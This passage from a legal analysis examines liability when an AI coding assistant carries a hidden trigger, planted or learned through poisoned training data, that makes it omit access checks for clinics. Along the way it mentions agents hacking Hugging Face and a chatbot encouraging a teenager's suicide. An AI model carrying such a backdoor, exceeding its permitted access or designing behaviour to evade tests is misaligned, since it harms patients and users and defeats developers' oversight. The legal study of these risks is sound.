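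Article 2 fits AI models imperfectly. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) described a trend among courts to treat software as goods, though some disagreed. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. A free download may not be a sale at all, because the Code defines a sale as a transfer of title for a price. A buyer normally has to sue within four years of delivery, whether or not it knew about the fault. If a trigger lies dormant for five years, the deadline passes before anyone is hurt, unless the seller explicitly promised future performance.

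### What current licences contain

In practice, contract terms usually disclaim the implied warranties. Section 7 of the Apache 2.0 licence provides the work "as is", without warranties of any kind, and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Section 8 excludes liability for damages under any legal theory, including negligence, except where applicable law imposes it, as it may for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

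The MIT licence is shorter and contains no such exception. It also supplies the software "as is" and exempts the authors from "any claim, damages or other liability". A court would still apply any limits the law imposes.

Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi models are among the strongest with open weights, based its licence for Kimi K2 on the MIT text. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, grants the usual rights to use, copy, alter and sell the software. Moonshot's one change, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a company to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" on any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. An injured person could at least learn from that display whose model was inside the product. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the same kind of licence in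 January 2026. The MIT disclaimer stays in place, so a company that builds on these models receives no promise about triggers. Terms can change between releases, and a company that moves to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has to read the licence again.

Paying customers do not necessarily get a stronger warranty. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business access to its closed models, Anthropic also supplies the service and its outputs "as is". It warrants only that it is authorized to enter the agreement and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. Customers have to judge whether an output suits their purpose. Neither side can recover lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses from the other. Any remaining liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product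 liability as well as breach of contract.

The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic indemnifies customers against claims that their use of the service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims by injured patients. Customers in turn indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims "related to" the inputs that they or their users provide. Because the trigger for hidden behaviour is often something a user typed, a supplier with this clause could try to pass a patient's claim back to the customer whose programmer named the clinic. The argument looks weak, because the indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the supplier's own wilful misconduct or violation of law. Courts in California, whose law governs the agreement for most customers, also want clear language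 before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

### Clauses against hidden code

Buyers with more bargaining power can insist on a clause in which the supplier promises that its software contains no virus, time bomb, back door or other malicious or disabling code. A dispute in 1990 showed many of them that they might need such a clause.

Revlon, the cosmetics company, hired Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley firm, to write stock-control software for two large warehouses under a $1.2 million contract. Revlon complained that the software never worked properly, and on 9 October it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel and would withhold further payments. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers in the early hours of 16 October and disabled the software. Both warehouses shut down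 for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Donald Gallagher, Logisticon's president, called this a repossession and told Revlon that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available".

The unpaid bill was very small compared with the value of the goods that Revlon could not ship. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the bill at $180,000 and the goods at up to $60 million, although Gitter gives $20 million for delayed deliveries. Revlon sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, but the companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether Logisticon was entitled to act as it did.

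In 1991, a federal court in Minnesota did rule on a similar complaint, brought by two farm-equipment dealers who had defaulted on payments for leased computers and software. It found that their contract authorized the supplier to switch the software off. A supplier that wants this power can therefore often get it by putting it in the contract, so it has little excuse for hiding the power from the customer.

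English law gives buyers of goods a promise of undisturbed possession that the seller cannot exclude. The Court of Appeal relied on it in *Rubicon v United Paints* (2000), where a supplier had put a time lock on a customer's computer system. But Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited (2000) 2 TCLR 453* notes that the court apparently never discussed whether the Sale of Goods Act covered a system of hardware and software, and a downloaded model is further from ordinary goods. A locked-out customer may also have to wait for a remedy. Pinsent Masons (2018) reported a case in which the High Court left a car dealership without access to its customer-management software after the supplier had locked the software remotely in a dispute over money.

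A typical no-malicious-code clause would cover a backdoor that the supplier planted in its own model, but it may not cover other triggers. Many clauses apply only to code "designed to" disable or damage a system, and nobody designed a trigger that training produced by accident. Some apply only to what the supplier knew. A supplier could also argue that weights are not code. The assistant wrote the insecure lines in the clinic's system, but the clause usually covers only the assistant itself.

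A buyer who wants real protection should ask the supplier for a promise about how the model will behave. The supplier could promise that the model will not write less secure code because a prompt contains a name, date or topic that the documentation does not mention, whatever the cause. Few suppliers would sign that without a cap on liability, since nobody can test every name. A right to inspect the supplier's testing may be easier to obtain. FMG Law, a US law firm, recommends that companies vet suppliers before they buy and audit them afterwards. Governments can put such demands into their purchasing rules, but a ten-person contractor generally has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

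The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a more modest promise in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009). Anyone who supplies software for money would promise that it contains no material hidden defects that the supplier knew about, and could not disclaim this promise. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation objected in a joint letter. The *Principles* do not bind courts. If courts adopted the rule, it would apply to a downstream developer that discovers the trigger and keeps selling the model, but not to one that is unaware of the trigger or gives its model away.

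### Terms that courts refuse to enforce

Courts usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps between businesses, even harsh ones, but they rarely let a company exclude liability in advance for deliberate harm. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code forbids this, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a company cannot even cap its damages for wilful injury. An "as is" clause therefore gives little protection to someone who deliberately plants hidden behaviour in a model. But striking out a cap only removes a defence, and the victim still needs a claim, such as fraud.

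Under section 276(3) of the German Civil Code, a contract cannot release anyone in advance from liability for their own intentional wrongdoing. The provision does not cover gross negligence, a very serious failure of care, but section 309 bars standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or for any negligence that causes bodily injury. German courts largely apply the same limits between businesses. Section 278, however, lets a company exclude liability for the intentional acts of people it uses to perform a contract. In an individually negotiated agreement, a developer might therefore exclude liability for an engineer's intentional wrongdoing, though not for its board's.

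German courts strike out an overbroad standard term completely instead of trimming it, so the MIT licence's blanket exclusion of liability would probably fail. Developers who release a free model may not need the exclusion, because German lawyers often treat a free licence as a gift, and a donor is generally liable only for intent and gross negligence.

Many US states also refuse to enforce a liability cap when the party it protects was grossly negligent. New York's highest court did so in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a case about a fire-alarm company, and held that gross negligence in this context means conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. English law has no separate rule for gross negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, and can exclude it for other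 losses only if the term is reasonable.

Delta Air Lines' case against CrowdStrike is now testing how far a customer can use gross negligence to recover more than its contract allows. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its costs at $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel. Its contract with CrowdStrike limited liability and excluded indirect losses, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to be in the "single-digit millions". According to TechTarget, that limit would not apply if Delta proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

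On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike go ahead. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta may try to prove gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta may also pursue a narrowed fraud claim over CrowdStrike's alleged promise to keep any "unauthorized back door" out of the airline's systems. Delta bases the trespass claim on its allegation that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. The fraud claim is the most relevant to hidden triggers, because it treats a supplier's promise about back doors as a possible fraud as well as a contract term.

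Ellerbe dismissed Delta's claims that CrowdStrike had misled it before the contract date of 30 June 2022, and rejected its attempt to avoid the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge as saying that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid the rule.

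The ruling shows only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim. CrowdStrike told investors in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, was still under way. Insurance has not spared United a dispute either. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the airline's insurer refuses to pay, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full.

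Delta's evidence offers some help to a company that missed a trigger. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on a single computer, whereas a trigger that depends on a client's name is much harder to find. A downstream developer that ran a sensible range of tests was therefore probably not grossly negligent. One that ran no tests is more exposed to liability, although the contractor would still have to show that testing would have revealed something.

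### Who pays for the clinic's losses

Suppose the original developer used the MIT licence and the downstream developer copied Anthropic's liability cap. The contractor promised the clinic, with no cap on its liability, that the records system would keep patients' files secure. The clinic spends $2 million on investigators, letters and a new system. It can recover that sum from the contractor without proving where the trigger came from, provided the contractor has the money.

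The contractor pays $40 a month for each of its ten programmers to use the assistant. If the downstream developer merely missed the trigger, the contractor can recover at most a year's fees, or $4,800. The downstream developer recovers nothing from the original developer. The contractor, a small firm with less chance of finding the trigger than either AI company, bears almost the whole loss because it promised the clinic far more than the downstream developer had promised it. It should have asked for matching terms, bought insurance or charged the clinic more.

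The result changes if the original developer's managers planted the behaviour. The downstream developer can then sue for fraud despite the MIT licence, if it relied on a misleading statement or dishonest concealment by the managers. The contractor and the clinic have no contract with the original developer, so they need a claim in tort. If a stranger poisoned the training data, nobody can sue the stranger in contract, because nobody made an agreement with them. The developers can still rely on their disclaimers against one another.

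None of these terms bind the patient, who signed nothing with either AI company. The clinic could not safely rely on a waiver handed out at reception. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. EU law also bars manufacturers from contracting out of product liability towards injured people.

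Airline passengers who had no contract with CrowdStrike did lose their suit against it, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. But according to CrowdStrike (2025), the original dismissal was based on a federal statute that overrides state-law claims related to airline services. That statute does not apply to clinics.

The companies' contracts can still decide who ultimately pays. If the patient wins $3 million from the downstream developer, the developer will look for an indemnity in its agreement with the contractor. If the indemnity is broad enough and a court enforces it, the contractor could owe $3 million over an assistant that cost it $4,800 a year.

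## The view that liability should depend on reasonable care

A negligence claim suits the patient because it requires neither a contract nor proof that the downstream developer meant harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability in tort. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

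### The case for negligence

Negligence covers developers that product liability does not. Product liability applies only to products that someone sells or distributes, usually for commercial reasons. On Ramakrishnan's analysis, it almost certainly excludes a group that publishes a model's weights without a commercial motive, a company that lets an insider steal a model, and a company that uses an untested model in its own offices. OpenAI, for example, had not sold anyone the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

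Negligence also lets juries consider a technology's benefits. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The same lessons help thousands of honest students, and the developer earns only a small part of their value. If the developer had to pay for every theft, it might stop offering the lessons. In a negligence case, the jury can ask whether offering them was justified. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also treats benefits to outsiders as one of the few features of AI that call for adjusting ordinary tort law.

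Some economists reply that a government could make developers pay for all the harm and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a company's reasons for withholding one risky feature. The subsidy would have to target that feature, and few governments could do this for a technology with so many uses.

The argument from benefits is weaker for hidden triggers, because nobody gains from an assistant that drops access checks for clinics. But society might lose the cheap assistant itself if small firms became afraid to build on models they did not train.

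A third advantage is that the standard of care can rise as knowledge grows. A company that sold a language model in 2019 had little reason to look for triggers, but one that sells a coding assistant in 2026 can read extensive research on them. The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance exactly what a jury will require. Calo concedes that negligence is hard to prove while norms of AI safety are still emerging, but thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

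The record in computer security is less encouraging. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, asked why software companies were not being held liable for insecure code and described the early claims as failures. In one, a federal court in New Jersey refused in 1979 to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". But those claimants were business customers with contracts, and an injured patient has a better claim than they did.

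### The patient's claim against the downstream developer

*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) settles most of the argument over duty. Donald MacPherson was driving his new Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. New York's highest court still upheld a verdict against Buick. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood, and Buick had not made one.

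The downstream developer is in much the same position. It put its name on a product whose most important part came from someone else. A dissenting judge in *MacPherson* objected that the wheel maker had supplied 80,000 wheels without trouble, and a firm that builds on a popular open-weight model will surely make a similar argument. Judges sometimes rule out a duty for policy reasons; car dealers, for example, need not check that customers have driving licences. A judge is less likely to do this for a company whose assistant writes software for hospitals.

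To prove breach, the patient has to identify something the developer should have done. If the developer ran only a standard test of programming skill, an expert witness could say that it should also have asked the assistant to write the same program for a bakery, a bank and a clinic, and compared the results. That would have taken little effort and could well have exposed this trigger. If the assistant had dropped the check only for one named company with an American codebase, the expert would find it much harder to name a test the developer should have run.

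Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence fails in such cases because nobody can name a reasonable precaution against behaviour that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all.

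This reply works for a model that its developer knows to be dangerous, but it is less useful against a small firm that sells a coding assistant built on a reputable model. The cricket club won its case because balls reached the road so rarely that the risk was too small to require precautions. The firm would likewise argue that triggers occur too rarely to require precautions.

Causation is harder to prove, because the patient must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The defence argued that nobody could tell whether the excess dose had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that when an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of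 accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

Herbosch also compares causation in AI cases with medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped. The patient could use Calabresi's reasoning, since a firm that skips tests for conditional behaviour is more likely to sell a model that has it. But the inference weakens as the trigger becomes better hidden. A jury could reasonably draw it if the trigger is the word "clinic", but should hesitate if the trigger needs two unusual conditions at once.

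Nobody would seriously dispute the last element, damage.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

The developer may call witnesses to testify that hardly any small firm tests a downloaded model for triggers. This evidence is relevant because a whole trade seldom ignores a precaution that is cheap and useful. A firm that did less than its competitors will usually struggle to show that it took reasonable care. One that did the same is safer, but it can still be liable. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm off the New Jersey coast in March 1928 because the tugs lacked working radio receivers, even though tug owners did not generally supply them.

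The tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when radio stations broadcast storm warnings. Other tugs heard the warnings and took shelter. These two had no working receivers, and each lost a barge. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs' owner shared the blame. The trial judge had relied on evidence that nearly all coastal tugs used radio. Hand saw no such general custom and did not think one was necessary. He reasoned that an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that a court can then require more than anyone in the industry does.

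A patient's lawyer will quote *The T.J. Hooper*. But a radio receiver cost little, and the captains knew that someone was broadcasting forecasts. A developer looking for an unknown trigger has to search a vast range of inputs for something that may not exist. The case therefore helps the patient only if some available test had a fair chance of finding the trigger. If one did, the developer can't defend itself by saying that nobody else used that test.

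*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further. Eye doctors in Washington State did not routinely test patients under forty for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 of them, making it nearly as rare as some triggers. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to it. The state's Supreme Court held her doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

Few courts have followed *Helling*, and in most malpractice cases doctors avoid liability if they do what other competent doctors do. Ramakrishnan notes that the legal scholars Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma have suggested a similar professional standard for AI developers. Such a standard would raise expectations in a field with good habits, but it could protect firms that don't test for triggers if few others do.

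### When someone else's crime is no excuse

The downstream developer will say that other people's crimes caused the injury. Someone may have planted the behaviour before the developer obtained the model, and thieves exploited the missing check after the clinic began using the records system.

US courts often reject that argument when the defendant was careless precisely because they failed to guard against that kind of crime. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, states this rule in section 449. A locksmith who fits a lock that doesn't work cannot blame the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. An access check has the same purpose. The rule also covers the planter's crime, because one of the main reasons to screen a downloaded model is that someone may have tampered with it.

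Two cases show the limits of liability for dangerous materials that other people misuse. After anthrax spores killed Robert Stevens, a newspaper photo editor, in 2001, his family sued the US government, alleging that the spores had come from one of its laboratories. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the makers of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the companies could not have foreseen that use.

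Fertiliser is safe in a farmer's hands and the bombers had to turn it into a weapon, whereas a missing access check is dangerous as it stands. The downstream developer's position is therefore closer to the laboratory's, although the danger is far smaller. The fertiliser case is more helpful to the original developer, especially if its model was sound at release and a stranger tampered with a copy.

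Courts generally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. If a missing check lets strangers change patients' files, an error in someone's treatment is foreseeable even if their motive is not. This weakens the argument, which a defence lawyer might still make, that thieves steal medical records to sell them and nobody would expect them to alter a dose.

British judges are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the flames damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords rejected the neighbours' claims against Littlewoods, the cinema's owner, which had not known of earlier break-ins and fires. But a company whose product writes the insecure code has done more to create the danger than Littlewoods, which had only left a building empty.

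### Why the clinic's claim is weaker

The same missing check cost the clinic $2 million, but the economic loss rule is an obstacle to recovering that money. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship could not use it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court refused the company compensation because it did not own the propeller. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit of another company's accounts.

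Judges worry that one mistake can cause financial losses that spread almost without limit, and they expect businesses to protect themselves by contract. A trigger in a popular model is a good example because it can harm every customer at once.

The clinic could argue that the altered record is damaged property. The law on this is unsettled, and a federal appeals court held in a 2003 insurance dispute that computer data is not tangible property. Even if the argument succeeded, it might cover only the altered file and not most of the cost of the investigators, the letters and the new system.

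Some courts make exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the employees sue their employer in negligence for financial losses, because the employer had collected their data and stored it carelessly. The court also held that the hackers' crime did not remove the employer's duty of care. Patients whose records the thieves copied could cite this case against the clinic, but the clinic would find it harder to use against the downstream developer, which never held the clinic's data.

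German law makes a similar distinction. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights against careless injury, but not wealth as such.

Ramakrishnan accepts the economic loss rule in general but thinks it produces bad results for AI. He imagines a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. A stranger who loses money by acting on those remarks cannot sue the trader. Under current doctrine, someone defrauded by a carelessly tested AI agent may also be unable to sue.

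He therefore proposes a wider duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them, and victims could recover even for purely financial or emotional harm. He justifies this partly by leading developers' promises to governments to guard against such behaviour. He does not want a general duty to avoid distress, which might let users sue because a company had withdrawn a chatbot they loved.

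The wider duty would help the clinic only if the assistant's conduct resembled a serious human wrong. A programmer who left out access checks to let thieves in would be a criminal, but if the programmer had just forgotten them, the clinic would have to rely on contract law. The assistant left out the checks only for health-care clients, which looks deliberate. If it learned the pattern from careless medical code, however, it is more like a programmer with a bad habit. The clinic may therefore have to prove where the behaviour came from to benefit from the reform, which it will often be unable to do.

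### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Evidence of carelessness is mostly inside the developer's own files, and finding it is expensive. Claimants can sometimes do without it under an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may likewise infer fault without examining the car's data.

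Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction doctrine" based on the same idea. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without further proof of breach. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

He offers several definitions of a malfunction: an act by the model that would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it, one that violates clear public expectations of safety, or one that goes against the developer's specific intentions. The choice of definition matters a great deal for hidden behaviour.

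If the original developer's managers ordered the backdoor, the assistant did what they intended, so under the last definition it did not malfunction. Public expectations are a better test here, since nobody expects a coding assistant to treat clinics worse than bakeries. The patient hardly needs the doctrine against the managers' company, because proof of the order would show something much worse than carelessness. The inference would be weak against the downstream developer, which may have tested sensibly and still missed a backdoor that its supplier knew how to hide.

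The doctrine fits better when a rogue employee planted the behaviour. The company decides who can change its training data, and outsiders cannot see how well it supervises those people. It is fair to make the company explain its controls, even though a determined insider can sometimes defeat good ones.

If a stranger poisoned the training data, the malfunction shows that the original developer's filters failed, but even good filters can fail because the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the developer has to screen an enormous amount of text. A jury would want to know whether the developer had filtered its data at all.

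The inference against the downstream developer is strongest if that developer caused the problem by fine-tuning the model on insecure health-care code, because it chose the examples and could have checked them. In that case, the original developer should normally not be liable. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless that developer had reason to distrust the university.

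But the patient will usually invoke the doctrine before anyone knows where the hidden behaviour came from. Several firms handled the model, whereas the warehouse in *Byrne* had one owner. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A court could require the same of the developers, though they worked separately and at different times, and the original developer may be abroad.

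Ramakrishnan's reason for the doctrine also fits hidden triggers less well than the cases that prompted it. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, he infers that the developer either skipped a test that would have revealed a serious risk or released the model despite knowing of it. A planter designs a backdoor to survive tests, so its existence is much weaker evidence that the company that missed it was careless. The milder version of the doctrine still seems reasonable, because it lets the patient reach a jury and lets the developer describe its tests. The stronger version could make a careful firm pay just because it cannot reconstruct what happened.

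### What AB 316 leaves to the developer

California has ruled out one of the excuses a defendant might give, that the AI system acted on its own. The rule is in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which LASST is using against OpenAI. It comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's labour federation supported the bill, and the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

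The defendant keeps most of its other arguments. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence and to offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

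The downstream developer could therefore still argue that no reasonable test would have found the trigger, that the thieves caused the injury, or that the original developer was more to blame. It could not argue that the assistant made its own decision and that nobody is responsible.

The ban on blaming the machine matters most when the behaviour was a by-product of training. If someone planted it, the developer can blame that person instead. Even in a by-product case, the developer can come close to the forbidden argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the model would learn. The ban may make little difference to developers in practice, because Ramakrishnan found no case in which one had answered a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. They had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

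### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to his own position is that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. Suppose an engineer at the downstream developer investigates the assistant, finds that it sometimes drops access checks, and writes a memo. The memo would exist only because someone investigated, and the patient's lawyer could later use it to prove what caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. That proof might lead to punitive damages (extra damages that punish the defendant).

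Makers of toxic chemicals have also been tempted to test too little, but regulators can order them to test. US law puts much less pressure on AI developers to do so. The temptation is especially strong with hidden triggers, because a model that has one can pass all the standard tests, and a company that stops at those tests has impressive results to show a jury.

Liability may also affect how companies release models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users typed and what the model answered. If it publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a selfish reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

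Failing to look is also negligent, and *The T.J. Hooper* supports this, but the patient still has to show that looking would probably have helped. A company might therefore rather be sued for not running a test than for ignoring a memo.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not remove the problem either, because evidence of bad behaviour would still increase the damages. Lawsuits do bring out some information, but only after someone has been hurt. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

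Legislators could also protect companies that investigate honestly. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already stops claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. A similar rule could cover the results of voluntary searches for triggers, but it would need an exception for companies that found a trigger and kept selling the model. Even with that exception, the rule would deprive some patients of their best evidence.

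Ramakrishnan prefers to give government bodies or independent experts the power to check that developers are investigating properly. The company that might be liable for what an investigation finds would then no longer be the only one deciding whether to investigate.

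## The view that the maker should pay without proof of fault

If the downstream developer tested its coding assistant sensibly and still missed the trigger, it will probably win the negligence case, and the injured patient will get nothing from the developer. Supporters of strict liability think this is the wrong result, because the patient was not careless either and had no say in which model the contractor used.

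### Why a careful company might still have to pay

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong. In 1944 the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour by inferring that the bottler had been careless, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that it should pay even if it had been careful. His view became California law in 1963 and then spread to most other states.

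Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, wants courts to apply this tradition to AI. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) lists the reasons that persuaded judges in cases like Escola's: the manufacturer is better placed to test the product, it can spread the cost of accidents through insurance or a higher price, and the victim can rarely prove what went wrong inside the factory. The last reason is especially strong for hidden triggers, because nobody can find one just by reading a model's weights.

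Spreading the cost works well for a single accident. If the downstream developer sells 50,000 subscriptions, the patient's $3 million comes to $60 each, or six weeks' fees at $40 a month. Coca-Cola's bottler did not face the risk of all its bottles exploding for the same reason, but the same trigger in a model could injure a hundred patients at different clinics. The bill would then be $6,000 per subscription, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying it.

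Sharkey also argues that product liability reveals information. Drug companies keep watching for side effects after a medicine goes on sale, partly because patients can sue them. Ramakrishnan fears that companies will instead avoid investigating if the results could be used against them. The drug example supports him almost as much as it supports Sharkey, because the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale, so lawsuits add to what the regulator already knows. Sharkey also wants AI to be reviewed in advance, and recommends product liability partly as a transitional measure.

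Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of disaster. Some AI disasters would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards, he reasons, so developers should pay for the risk earlier. For example, one patient's injury might show that the same assistant had left hundreds of medical systems open to thieves. The developer would then pay for some of that danger even if nobody had exploited the other systems, though a jury would have to guess how large the danger was.

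### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI the same way. He argues that the law should accept developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails will never be perfect. He points out that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. Renee Henson, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, has made a similar argument for catastrophic harm.

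Under this rule, the patient would not have to identify a defect or settle whether a model is a product. A jury would not have to decide what counts as good testing in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro would let victims claim the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the company using it.

But the usual legal test is hard to meet. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and the activity must not be in common use. Coding assistants are now common, and most of what they write could not hurt anyone. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for physical harm rather than stolen data or lost money. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on a computer leads to physical injury, as it did in the patient's case but not the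 clinic's.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows another difficulty. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner wanted the shipper to pay without proof of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused because proper maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. By the same reasoning, strict liability is unnecessary for a trigger that ordinary testing would reveal. It is much easier to justify for a trigger that no reasonable test would have found, which is where the patient's negligence claim is weakest.

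Even then, a judge might apply the rule only to the most capable models, because a small firm's coding assistant is far less dangerous than dynamite.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Product liability is a more promising route for the patient, but US law is stricter about some kinds of defect than others. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does, and the maker is then liable even if it was careful.

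A design defect is a fault in the plan, so it affects every unit built to that plan. Sharkey explains that most courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. Some also require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. This approach is close to negligence, because the jury again asks what a sensible company would have done.

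A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a danger that is not obvious. A general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't alert the contractor to the problem with clinics, but nobody can give a specific warning about a trigger they don't know exists. The duty to warn is more useful after the sale, when a seller that learns of a serious danger, or should have learned of it, may have to warn its customers. The downstream developer that discovers the trigger and keeps selling without telling customers would therefore face a serious risk of liability.

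### Is a poisoned model like a cracked bottle?

The patient would prefer to call the trigger a manufacturing defect. Suppose a stranger poisoned the original developer's training data. The developer wanted a model that writes access checks for everyone and got one that leaves them out for clinics. The patient's lawyer can argue that the model, like the cracked bottle, departs from its intended design, and that the quality of the developer's filters is irrelevant.

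The developer will reply that every copy of the poisoned model has the same flaw. Escola's bottle, by contrast, differed from the thousands of sound bottles around it. Lawyers usually treat an ordinary software bug as a design fault because every copy contains it.

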